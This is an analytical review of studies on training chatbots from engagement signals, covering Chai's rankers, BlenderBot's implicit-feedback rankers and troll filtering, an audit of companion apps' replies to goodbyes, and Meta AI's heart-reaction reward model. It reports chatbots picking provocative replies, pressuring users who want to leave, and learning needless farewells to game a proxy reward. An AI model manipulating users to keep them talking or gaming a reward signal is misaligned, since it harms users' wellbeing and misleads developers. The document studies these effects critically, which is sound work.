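Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84.3% of their ratings. They gave three stars in 10.8%, two in 3.1% and one in 1.6%. With so many ratings at the top, the scale has a ceiling effect. Users who give an acceptable reply four stars cannot rate a wonderful one any higher.

| Rating the ranker learned to predict | Change in conversation length |
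|---|---|
| Two stars or more | +8.70 ± 2.54% |
| Three stars or more | +9.81 ± 2.57% |
| Four stars | +1.24 ± 2.47% |

The gain from the four-star label is smaller than its margin of error, so it may be zero. The other two gains are clearly positive but too close together to rank. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding replies that would get one or two stars is more important for a ranker than seeking out those that would get four.

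An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all rated replies are good and half are poor, and users rate them as follows.

| Rating | Good replies | Poor replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stars | 88% | 80.6% | 84.3% |
| Three stars | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| One or two stars | 1% | 8.4% | 4.7% |

The last column closely matches Chai's real ratings. Before seeing a rating, a developer would give a reply a 50% chance of being good. A four-star rating raises that chance only to 52%, because poor replies also nearly always get four stars. But a reply with one or two stars has an 89% chance of being poor. In this example, good and poor replies get three stars equally often, as they would if the choice between three and four stars depended only on how strictly a user rates.

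The four-star label counts those three-star replies as failures. In both the example and Chai's data, they outnumber one- and two-star replies by more than two to one, so most of the failures the ranker learns from are replies that users may have liked well enough. The label for three stars or more counts only one- and two-star replies as failures. In the example, good replies are 7.4 percentage points more likely than poor ones to get a positive label under either rule, but the four-star rule adds so much random variation that the developer needs about three times as many ratings to detect the gap.

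Even the better star labels lengthened conversations far less than the continuation label, which gave a 50.9% gain when the team trained a larger GPT-2 model on 12 million examples. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data, since users supply many more endings and retries than ratings. Another part comes from the measure, because a ranker trained to predict whether users will continue has an advantage in a test of how long they continue. A fairer comparison would use a measure that none of the rankers was trained to predict.

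### Thirty days later, the order was different

The team made such a comparison for the continuation and retry labels. It gave each new user one of four versions of the chatbot for thirty days. Three versions used the smallest GPT-2 ranker, each trained on a different label, and the fourth had no ranker. The table shows the changes relative to the fourth.

| What the ranker learned to predict | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 | Retry rate |
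|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1 ± 4.4% | −8.7% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7 ± 4.5% | −7.9% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3 ± 4.5% | −8.2% |

The continuation label is 20 points better than the retry label on length, a difference far larger than the margins of 1 to 3 points in Chai's other tests of length. However, the retry label is about twice as good on retention.

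The difference in retention is 12.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on that difference is √(4.4² + 4.5²), or about 6.3 points, half the difference. The difference just reaches the usual 95% threshold if the published margins are one standard error, and passes it easily if they are 95% ranges. The real margin is probably somewhat smaller, because both groups were compared with the same baseline and any error in the baseline affects both. The reversal is therefore probably real, but it comes from one experiment, and no other team has repeated it on a different app.

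The combined label's lead over the retry label is weaker evidence, because it is only 5.6 points of retention and the margin of error is about 6.4. Its 18.2-point lead over the continuation label is much more secure. A developer who chose by conversation length would have picked the continuation label and lost that extra retention.

In the thirty-day test, conversation length was a reasonable guide to whether a ranker was better than none, but a poor guide to which ranker was best. All three rankers increased both length and retention, but the group with the longest conversations had the smallest rise in retention. Irvine and colleagues do not draw this lesson in their summary, where they write that an increase in conversation length of up to 70% "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. The group with the 30.3% rise in retention had conversations only 16.8% longer.

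It is unclear why the retry label did so well, but it may be because a retry is a complaint about a particular reply, whereas people stop talking for many reasons unrelated to the reply. A ranker that predicts continuation may also learn to favour replies that call for an immediate answer. The BlenderBot experiments in the next section show more clearly how this affects content. Neither explanation accounts for the last column of the table, where the ranker trained to avoid retries reduced them no more than the ranker trained on continuation did. Less frequent retrying therefore does not by itself explain why more users came back.

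Part of the reversal may come from differences in which users stayed. The team averaged conversation length over all thirty days, and a version that retains more users may retain more people who talk only briefly. Suppose one version keeps 100 enthusiasts, whose conversations average 40 messages, and another keeps the same enthusiasts plus 25 casual users, whose conversations average 10. If everyone has the same number of conversations, the second version has more users and more total messages, but its average is 34. Comparing conversation lengths on the first day, before users have had time to leave, would remove this effect.

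In the thirty-day test, the retry label lengthened conversations by only 3.6%, less than either of the two better star labels did in theirs, but raised retention by about a quarter. A small gain in length can therefore accompany a large gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues tested the star labels only on length, so their experiment does not show that stars are worse than retries at bringing users back, or that users were less satisfied with the replies that stars selected. They suggested combining all three kinds of label in future work.

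Each ranker's gain in retention grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days, so it rose about as much between days 15 and 30 as between days 1 and 2. Irvine and colleagues interpret this as exponential decay, but it fits a power law better, in which users leave more slowly the longer they have stayed. Under exponential decay, a fixed share of the remaining users would leave each day, and the gain would grow faster and faster with the number of days.

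*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such a power law to compare further chatbots on Chai's app. Vicuna at first retained fewer users than the baseline, but its retention relative to the baseline then improved faster than that of any other version tested. A developer who tested such a chatbot for only a few days might therefore reject it, even though they might prefer it after a few months.

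### What the experiments did not measure

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* is a preprint from the company whose product it evaluates, and it is visibly unfinished. It gives the gain from setting K to 2 as "X%", also has an X in place of the margin for sixteen candidates, and includes the table of retry results twice. These errors do not affect the numbers in the thirty-day test, but they suggest that nobody checked the manuscript closely before its release.

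The results include only relative gains, not the baseline. A 30.3% rise in retention could mean that 13 users in a hundred return on day 30 instead of 10, or 2.6 instead of 2. Both would be valuable to Chai, but the first would affect five times as many people.

More importantly, the team did not measure whether users were better off. Conversation length and retention may increase because a user enjoys a story, or because she is lonely and finds it hard to stop. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) describes a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on Chai's app, which his wife said he had used more and more. His growing use would have counted as success on both of Chai's metrics. A co-founder of Chai told Vice, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, that the company itself had optimised the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging.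 However, a single case cannot show whether training on user signals contributed to his death.

### What Chai says it did next

Chai's later methods are known mainly from its own accounts. Chai Research says it assembled 170 million labelled examples and tried two ways of combining the signals. It could train a separate reward model for each signal and add up the models' scores, or train a single model on a joint label. The separate models did no better and were harder to run, so the company chose the joint label for retries and conversation endings.

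A timeline in Chai Research's *Strategic Round II* dates the company's first best-of-four ranker to March 2023. In May, the company used Proximal Policy Optimization to train the language model itself to make users less likely to end a session. In June it introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals to reduce retries and lengthen sessions, and in December it moved to best-of-eight selection.

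In March 2024 Chai added Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of replies, one marked as preferred, without a separate reward model. The company credits this with a 20% increase in engagement, and credits a further reinforcement learning method, added in March 2025, with a 15% increase. Outsiders cannot check these figures because Chai's timeline gives no group sizes or margins of error. By November 2025 the company said this training was meant to increase revenue and screen time.

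Lu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Chai, warned that retention may not perfectly match what developers care about. They added the average time spent per visiting user as a more direct measure, reasoning that high-quality conversations hold people's attention for longer. Irvine and colleagues had made the same assumption about conversation length, which they measured in messages rather than minutes. Lu and colleagues did not test this assumption against users' own judgements.

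William Beauchamp, Chai's founder, said in the Latent Space interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU* that thirty-day tests were far too slow for a team that wanted to try dozens of language models a day. Chai therefore began showing users two replies from different models and asking which they preferred. About 5,000 replies were enough to rank a model, and the wait fell from thirty days to around three hours.

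Side-by-side choices are explicit feedback, and they avoid the ceiling in star ratings because users cannot give both replies the top score. But they record only which reply a user likes at that moment, and that can be misleading. Beauchamp, for example, said he could make any language model 20% funnier to users by training it to swear, and asked whether such gains in preference were real or superficial. A three-hour vote also cannot show who will still be using the app a month later, and in the thirty-day test, a quick measure had already ranked models in the wrong order for retention.

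The system still ranked replies. Beauchamp said the app generated sixteen candidates for each message and showed the reply only when it was complete, because a ranker cannot compare unfinished replies. He described a simple reward model as one that predicts whether the user will respond, which is the same target as the continuation label.

In a June press release, Chai AI (2026) reported that a newer reinforcement learning algorithm increased day-30 retention by 4%. The margin of error in the 2023 test was about 4.5%, so the company would need considerably larger groups than it used then to distinguish a 4% gain from chance.

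In a second release, in July, Chai AI (2026) describes a new safety system and names users' "long-term wellbeing" as a goal, alongside delighting customers. The safeguards include moderation of user-created characters, more human oversight, and red teaming, in which staff try to get past the protections. Red teaming can show whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content, but not whether a month of daily conversations leaves people happier or lonelier. Chai could find out by asking the users in a thirty-day test how they are doing at the start and again at the end, including those who have stopped using the app.

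## BlenderBot: what changed when replies were chosen to keep users talking

Chai's live tests showed that a ranker trained on continuation lengthens conversations, but Chai did not report what the selected replies said. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained rankers on several implicit signals from BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, and compared the replies each ranker chose. The ranker trained to elicit another message from the user chose more controversial replies, and human judges did not prefer its choices to the chatbot's ordinary replies. A ranker trained to make users express joy chose fewer controversial replies, and the judges preferred them.

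### Six ways to label the same reply

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 to collect real conversations (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022), which it later released to researchers. Pang and colleagues used 3.1 million of the chatbot's replies from August 2022 to January 2023 and labelled each one based on the user's next message.

| Signal | The reply counts as good if the user's next message |
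|---|---|
| Replied | exists |
| 20 words | has at least 20 words |
| 5 words | has at least 5 words |
| Not negative | is positive or neutral in tone and has at least 5 words |
| Positive | is positive in tone and has at least 5 words |
| Joy | expresses joy and has at least 5 words |

"Replied" is the same as Chai's continuation label with K set to 1. For the last three signals, the team used existing classifiers to judge the tone or emotion of each message. It set a five-word minimum because these classifiers struggled with very short messages and a very short answer may mean the user has lost interest.

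Suppose a user mentions that she has stopped eating meat, the chatbot calls vegetarians self-righteous, and she replies with 30 angry words. The chatbot's remark is a success under the first three labels and a failure under the other three.

For each signal, the team trained a classifier to predict the label from the chatbot's reply and the conversation before it. On balanced data, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers were between 60.3% and 76.1% accurate, with 67.8% for "replied". Some of that accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the reply. For example, a user who has just said goodbye will probably not write again, whatever the chatbot says. Accuracy of that kind doesn't help a ranker choose among replies to the same message, because the conversation is the same for all of them.

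Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send, with thresholds of 2, 3, 5 and 10. The best accuracy was 58.7%, and predicting the total number of words in those messages reached 59.5%. They dropped both signals because they considered anything below 60% too low. Whether a user sends ten more messages presumably depends more on the nine replies still to come than on the current one. However, Chai had got longer conversations with K = 2 than with K = 1, so a signal that is hard to predict may still be useful to a ranker.

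### A near-perfect score without better replies

For each test conversation, the team applied best-of-20 selection to a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. Crowdworkers compared the selected reply with the same model's ordinary reply and chose the one that was more "sensible, engaging, and friendly", or called it a tie. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The team also tried a ranker that used no user feedback and picked the reply to which the language model gave the highest probability.

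| Ranker | Classifier's average score, ordinary → selected | Judges preferred ordinary / selected / neither | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Model's own probability | – | 27 / 30 / 43% | 16% | 7% | 43% |
| Replied | 0.957 → 0.999 | 33 / 32 / 35% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| 20 words | 0.332 → 0.708 | 31 / 43 / 26% | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
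| 5 words | 0.587 → 0.740 | 31 / 36 / 33% | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| Not negative | 0.524 → 0.634 | 29 / 37.5 / 33.5% | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| Positive | 0.506 → 0.742 | 31.5 / 38 / 30.5% | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Joy | 0.486 → 0.766 | 27 / 36.5 / 36.5% | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

If the score for "replied" is read as a probability, selection cut the predicted chance that the user would leave from 4.3% to 0.1%, but the judges saw no improvement. As Pang and colleagues point out, picking the highest of 20 scores necessarily raises the average score, so the rise is not evidence of better replies. The team also did not show the selected replies to live users, so there is no evidence that conversations became longer.

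The judges compared only 100 pairs for "replied". The margin of error on the difference between 33% and 32% is about 16 points, so the comparison could have missed a real gain as large as the 12-point gain for the 20-word signal.

The evidence for the other signals' wins is also weaker than it looks. Pang and colleagues collected a second 100 comparisons only for the 20-word, sentiment and joy signals, which had done well enough in the first 100. Counting the first 100 in the total favours signals that got lucky early. They report joy's lead of 73 wins to 54 losses as statistically significant, but by a simple two-sided test, a lead that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

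More accurate classifiers did not reliably select better replies. The classifier for "not negative" was the least accurate of the six, yet the replies it selected led by 8.5 points. The classifier for "replied" was more accurate but produced no gain. Predicting a signal accurately does little to help a ranker if the signal is only weakly related to quality.

### Provocation, questions and cheerfulness

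Pang and colleagues suggest that the "replied" ranker picked controversial remarks because they provoke users into replying again. This is possible because the label treats an angry reply the same as a grateful one.

The percentages for behaviour come from 200 replies per ranker. Selecting for "replied" raised controversial replies from 34 to 49, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 95% threshold. The rise in unfriendly replies, from 18 to 25, is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance. Selecting for joy halved controversial replies to 17, a fall of about 2.6 standard errors. But the team compared seven rankers with the baseline on six measures, and about two of those 42 comparisons would cross the threshold by luck alone.

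The "replied" ranker chose 49 controversial replies and the joy ranker 17, a difference of 4.4 standard errors. The choice of signal therefore almost certainly affected how often a ranker picked controversial replies. The evidence that the "replied" ranker was worse than no ranker at all is much weaker.

Rewarding engagement did not always make replies more controversial. The 20-word signal left the controversy rate at 17% and had the largest lead with the judges. Although the judges were told to value friendliness, this signal also produced as many unfriendly replies as the "replied" signal did, so a ranker can win more comparisons than it loses and still be rude to some users more often.

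The labels for these behaviours came from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, an OpenAI model from 2023. The team checked it on 50 examples per behaviour and found that it agreed with their own labels more than 90% of the time. For rare behaviours, that is weak evidence of accuracy, because if 9% of replies are unfriendly, a labeller that calls every reply friendly is right 91% of the time. For controversy, the team asked the model a question without a definition or examples. For off-topic replies, they gave it eight worked examples, one of which pairs a conversation about television with an explanation about Cape Cod and fashion. If the model's errors were unrelated to the ranker, they would mostly obscure differences between rankers, but nobody has checked whether they were unrelated.

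All the rankers increased the share of replies that sought information, usually by asking a question. The share rose from 32.5% to 47.5% with the "replied" ranker and to 60% with the "not negative" ranker. Ranking by the model's own probability also raised the share, to 43%, so the user signals do not account for the whole increase. Questions are an easy way to get an answer, but not all of these were good. With the joy ranker, 8% of replies sought off-topic information, compared with 3% without a ranker.

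The joy label has its own bias. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may also prevent serious discussion, such as sharing indignation about an injustice or talking about something that went wrong that day. Suppose a user says her dog has died. If the chatbot asks about the dog and she writes that she misses him, the chatbot's reply fails under the joy label. If it changes the subject to her holiday and she cheers up for a moment, its reply succeeds. The team did not test whether this happened.

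Pang and colleagues propose keeping the implicit signals and adding safeguards. When they left out replies the ranker had selected that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the lead for joy grew from 9.5 to about 17 points. Some of that growth is unsurprising, because they removed the ranker's worst replies and appear to have kept the ordinary model's worst replies.

### Users who give misleading feedback

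BlenderBot also attracted people who wanted to make it misbehave. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. These averaged 25.2 messages, compared with 22.1 for the others, but crowdworkers judged 77% of the chatbot's replies in them to be good, compared with 86% in the others. A ranker trained on conversation length would therefore treat many of these adversarial conversations as successes.

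Users could also press thumbs up or down. Crowdworkers rated 90% of the replies with a thumbs-up as good, compared with 82.5% of replies without feedback and about half of those with a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down was still more informative than a thumbs-up, since the share of good replies was over 30 points lower than without feedback, while for a thumbs-up it was 7 points higher. Low ratings were also more informative than high ones in Chai's star ratings.

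Some of the disagreement is honest, but some users mislead the chatbot deliberately. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls these users trolls and tests ways to filter them out. It uses small training sets in which users marked messages as safe or unsafe. In one test, half of the users were simulated trolls who gave the wrong answer 80% of the time. A classifier trained on honest users alone misclassified 4% of new messages, while one trained on the mixture misclassified 31%.

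To find suspicious labels, the team divided the data into parts and compared the users' labels in each part with the predictions of a classifier trained on the other parts. Deleting each label that contradicted the prediction cut the error rate to 19%. Deleting all labels from users who contradicted the predictions too often gave 23%, because this also removed the trolls' correct labels. Removing the worst users entirely and then everyone else's suspicious labels cut the rate to 12%. With perfect knowledge of what to remove, it would have been 8%.

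All the filters failed against trolls who wrote only subtly unsafe messages and marked every one as safe. Training without a filter gave an error rate of 21%, and five of the six filters raised it to between 28% and 38%. The classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so it could not detect the false labels.

These filters rely on the majority being right. If most users approve of agreeable wrong answers, a careful user who marks them down will often contradict the classifier, and a filter that removes her feedback as trolling makes the bias worse. Filtering false votes also does nothing about implicit signals. When a troll keeps insulting the chatbot, the label that the conversation continued is accurate, even though it does not indicate a good reply.

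On BlenderBot's own data, filtering by user helped only a little. Xu and colleagues had 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and a reward model trained on them agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages. Removing unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both kinds of data reached 89.2%. The test favours the crowdworker labels because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages, but training on a smaller set of trusted labels again helped far more than removing unreliable users.

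Meta then used a reward model trained on user feedback, crowdworker labels and safety data to produce a new version of the chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. Meta trained the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%. In a live test of 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% for the old version.

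### Companion apps that answer a goodbye with pressure

The continuation label creates an especially bad incentive when a user says goodbye. A polite answer usually ends the conversation and gets a label of 0, while an answer that makes the user hesitate gets a 1. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond to goodbyes.

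The researchers audited six popular apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
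| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. It excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The researchers defined manipulation broadly. About a third of the manipulative answers only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while 13% described holding her back, for example by grabbing her arm.

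The audit does not establish that training on conversation length caused any of this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of other training. On some of the apps the chatbots play characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling to the user without any training on engagement. Chai, which has trained on continuation, had the lowest rate of the five, but this is only weak evidence against a simple link because the other companies may have trained on similar signals. A direct test would train a copy of a language model on continuation, then compare how the copy and the original answer the same goodbyes under the same instructions.

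The team's experiments show that such answers work. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six scripted answers. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these answers and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

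| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative answer, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Many users replied only to be polite to the chatbot. A developer counting messages would record all of these messages as engagement.

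Three of the answers also made people significantly more inclined to stop using the app. If they acted on that, training on the next message would lengthen conversations but lower retention. However, people were reacting to an imaginary app, and the team did not track whether anyone left.

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and did not make them more likely to want to quit. De Freitas and colleagues tested this promise again with 1,160 people, half of whom received a neutral goodbye instead. The promise made people more curious and kept them talking, whether they had already chatted for five minutes or fifteen, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing more than the neutral group did.

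## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues used feedback to change the language model itself in Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, whereas BlenderBot's rankers chose among finished replies. The feedback was the heart that a user can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested all three on live users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. It also used the word "bye" four times as often, sometimes to people who had given no sign of wanting to leave.

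### Why hearts and not thumbs

The team wanted a signal that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to whether people keep using the product. To compare hearts with thumbs, they used logistic regression to estimate how each reaction on a user's first day on Meta AI related to the odds that the user was still active between days 8 and 14. The regression held other factors fixed, including how many messages the user sent and how often they generated images that first day.

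When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean that 31.6% stay, and 5% higher odds would mean 31.0%.

Han and colleagues call each association statistically significant but give no margins of error, so hearts may not predict retention better than thumbs up. They also chose hearts because the replies that received them tended to be positive and encouraging. This makes hearts easy to interpret, but also means they partly measure tone.

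None of this shows that getting more hearts makes users stay. Someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely both to give hearts and to come back. The same may be true of someone who uses it for company rather than for practical tasks such as converting units. The regression controls for how much people used Meta AI on the first day, but not for why they used it or how much they liked it.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a drug by a measurement that stands in for survival. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths. The drug was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* therefore recommends asking whether a treatment might do harm through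 effects that the measurement doesn't capture. A chatbot that gets heart reactions by ending conversations warmly could do such harm if users leave without getting what they came for.

Even if the link between hearts and retention were causal, a 28% rise in hearts would have little effect, because it takes them only from 0.100% to 0.128% of replies. If the regression used the share of replies with a heart, this rise of 0.028 percentage points is about 1/357 of the 10-point difference and would increase the odds of retention by roughly 0.02%.

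Meta could have tested the link directly. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how companies can use old A/B tests to find short-term metrics that move with long-term outcomes. Han and colleagues had ten such tests of earlier models and the live test of their three new versions, but they do not report how any of these models affected retention.

### A reward model for a rare reaction

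A random sample of a million Meta AI replies would contain about 1,000 hearts. A model trained on that sample could have a very low average penalty by predicting a 0.1% chance of a heart for every reply. The team therefore raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, using a dataset of 100,000 replies with hearts and 900,000 without. Collecting that many hearts at the natural rate would take about 100 million replies.

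Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply and the label. The reward model, which the team calls P[Love], is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that outputs a single probability instead of text. The team trained it with binary cross-entropy, the penalty described in the first section.

The added hearts inflate the model's scores. The odds of a heart in the training data are about 111 times the natural odds, so a reply with a true 0.1% chance of getting a heart should score about 10%. This does not change which reply ranks higher, because the odds rise by the same factor for every reply.

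On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen reply with a heart above a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations, so some of the accuracy may come from recognising the situation, such as a thank-you at the end of a long chat, rather than the better reply, as with the BlenderBot classifiers.

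Han and colleagues tested whether labels from separate conversations can teach a model to choose between replies to the same message. They took a public dataset in which annotators had compared pairs of replies, randomly kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

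That is encouraging for developers who have only yes-or-no feedback, but hearts are harder to learn from. In the test, a reply's label depended on how it compared with another reply to the same message. Whether a reply gets a heart depends heavily on the conversation and the person, so a reward model's scores can reflect those influences rather than qualities of the reply.

### Mixing hearts with helpfulness and safety

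The team combined P[Love] with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in every run, and P[Love] at 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version.

Including hearts brings the sum of these weights above 1, so helpfulness makes up a smaller share of the total. In the aggressive version, its share falls from 70% to 54%, and hearts make up 23%. Some loss of helpfulness would therefore be unsurprising even if hearts and helpfulness never conflicted.

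The method is a variant of one that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues developed at Meta in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). They sort messages by task and give each task its own rewards, because they object to scoring every message with the same weighted sum of rewards. A mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness, for instance, may suit ordinary questions but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

In the Meta AI runs, the safety reward model scored replies to harmful requests, the helpfulness reward model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, and P[Love] scored replies to messages from real users. For each message, the language model generated four candidate replies and trained on the one with the highest score. A penalty limited its drift from the original model.

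Separating the messages keeps P[Love] from being applied to the harmful requests used in safety training. But it also means that no helpfulness score penalized needless farewells when the model trained on messages from real users. Only the drift penalty and whatever the model had learned from the other two sets of messages discouraged them.

### What a correlation of 0.95 establishes

Before training on P[Love], the team checked whether its scores could predict how many hearts a new model would get. They used ten models that Meta had already tested on live users, none trained specifically to win hearts. Each model answered the same 10,000 messages, and P[Love] scored the answers. The correlation between a model's average score and the change in hearts during its live test was 0.95.

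With only ten models, the 95% range for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, assuming the models are independent. Because even the lower figure is high, the company can use P[Love] to predict when an ordinary new model will receive fewer hearts, without exposing users to it.

The result does not extend to a model trained to score well on P[Love]. Suppose, using invented numbers, that P[Love] gives replies containing "bye" four times the average score, but they get only twice the average number of hearts. If all ten models use the word in between 0.5% and 1% of replies, this error changes their average scores by at most 1% relative to one another, and the correlation remains excellent. If training then produces a model that says "bye" in 30% of its replies, the same error inflates its score by 60% of the old average.

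*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this limit in its definition, which requires a proxy to correlate with the true goal only for the behaviour of a reference model. A later section explains how optimisation breaks such correlations.

The check also compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, so it doesn't measure quality. A reward model could predict hearts perfectly and still reinforce bad habits if users give hearts for the wrong reasons. Han and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend using P[Love] to approve new models only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

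An average can also hide losses for some users. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for assessing quick measurements in A/B tests, requires those measurements to be reliable in every group of users. In Meta's live test, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A model could gain enough hearts there to raise the average while giving worse answers to people who want help with a spreadsheet and rarely give hearts.

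### The live test in counts

The team assigned users at random to the three versions and recorded the reactions to at least a million messages per version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
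| Harmful replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is 280 extra hearts per million replies, or about one per 3,600 replies. With every version, more than 998,000 of each million replies got no heart, and heart counts cannot be used to tell whether those replies improved. Reporting only the percentage would make a change in a rare reaction look like a change in most people's experience.

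The 95% range for the aggressive version runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million, and for the moderate version from 7 to 187. These ranges are calculated as if every message were independent, but one enthusiastic user may give many hearts. If this clustering makes the variance 18% larger than the formula assumes, the moderate version's gain of 97 hearts is no longer statistically significant. The aggressive version's gain would still be significant if the variance were more than eight times as large as assumed.

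P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after training. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, compared with actual gains in hearts of 9.7% and 28%, and both predictions were within the margins of error. The model had learned to do what gets hearts, but some of this behaviour did not help users.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness dropped by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the 16% drop to about 2%. The difference between two scores is more informative. In the formula that Xu and colleagues give for this kind of reward model, the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two replies is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first reply's score minus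 the second's. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, so annotators should prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The moderate version scored 0.07 below the baseline, so they should prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time.

Those are predictions, not annotators' actual choices. The baseline's training also focused more on this same helpfulness score, so part of its lead may come from learning to score well on the reward model rather than from being more helpful.

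The safety figures are less clear. Harmful replies rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, but the team does not give the number of test messages. A difference of that size would need about 4,200 messages per version to reach the usual 95% threshold. The aggressive version was no worse than the moderate one, so the results do not show that putting more weight on hearts steadily made the model less safe.

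### How the model learned to say goodbye

People often give a heart to end a conversation. For example, a user might thank Meta AI for helping with a birthday message, then tap the heart when the chatbot wishes her a wonderful day. She may be grateful for the birthday message, but the heart is attached to the farewell.

This happened often enough that, in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. P[Love] learned this pattern and gave high scores to farewells. Its input included the conversation, so it could in principle have learned that a farewell is welcome only when the user is leaving. But it had few examples of farewells at the wrong moment, because the chatbots that produced the data seldom made that mistake.

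When the language model generated four candidate replies in training, a friendly farewell could therefore score highest even if the user wanted to keep talking. Training on the highest-scoring reply then made farewells more likely in the next round. If "bye" appeared in 0.72% of candidates and P[Love] always gave the highest score to a reply containing it, one round of best-of-four would raise the rate to 2.8%, the level the aggressive version reached after its whole training run. So either P[Love] scored replies with "bye" highest much less consistently than that, or the drift penalty and the other rewards limited the increase.

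Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps the conversation open, so it rarely comes when people give hearts. The BlenderBot rankers, which learned from users' next messages, tended to favor more follow-up questions.

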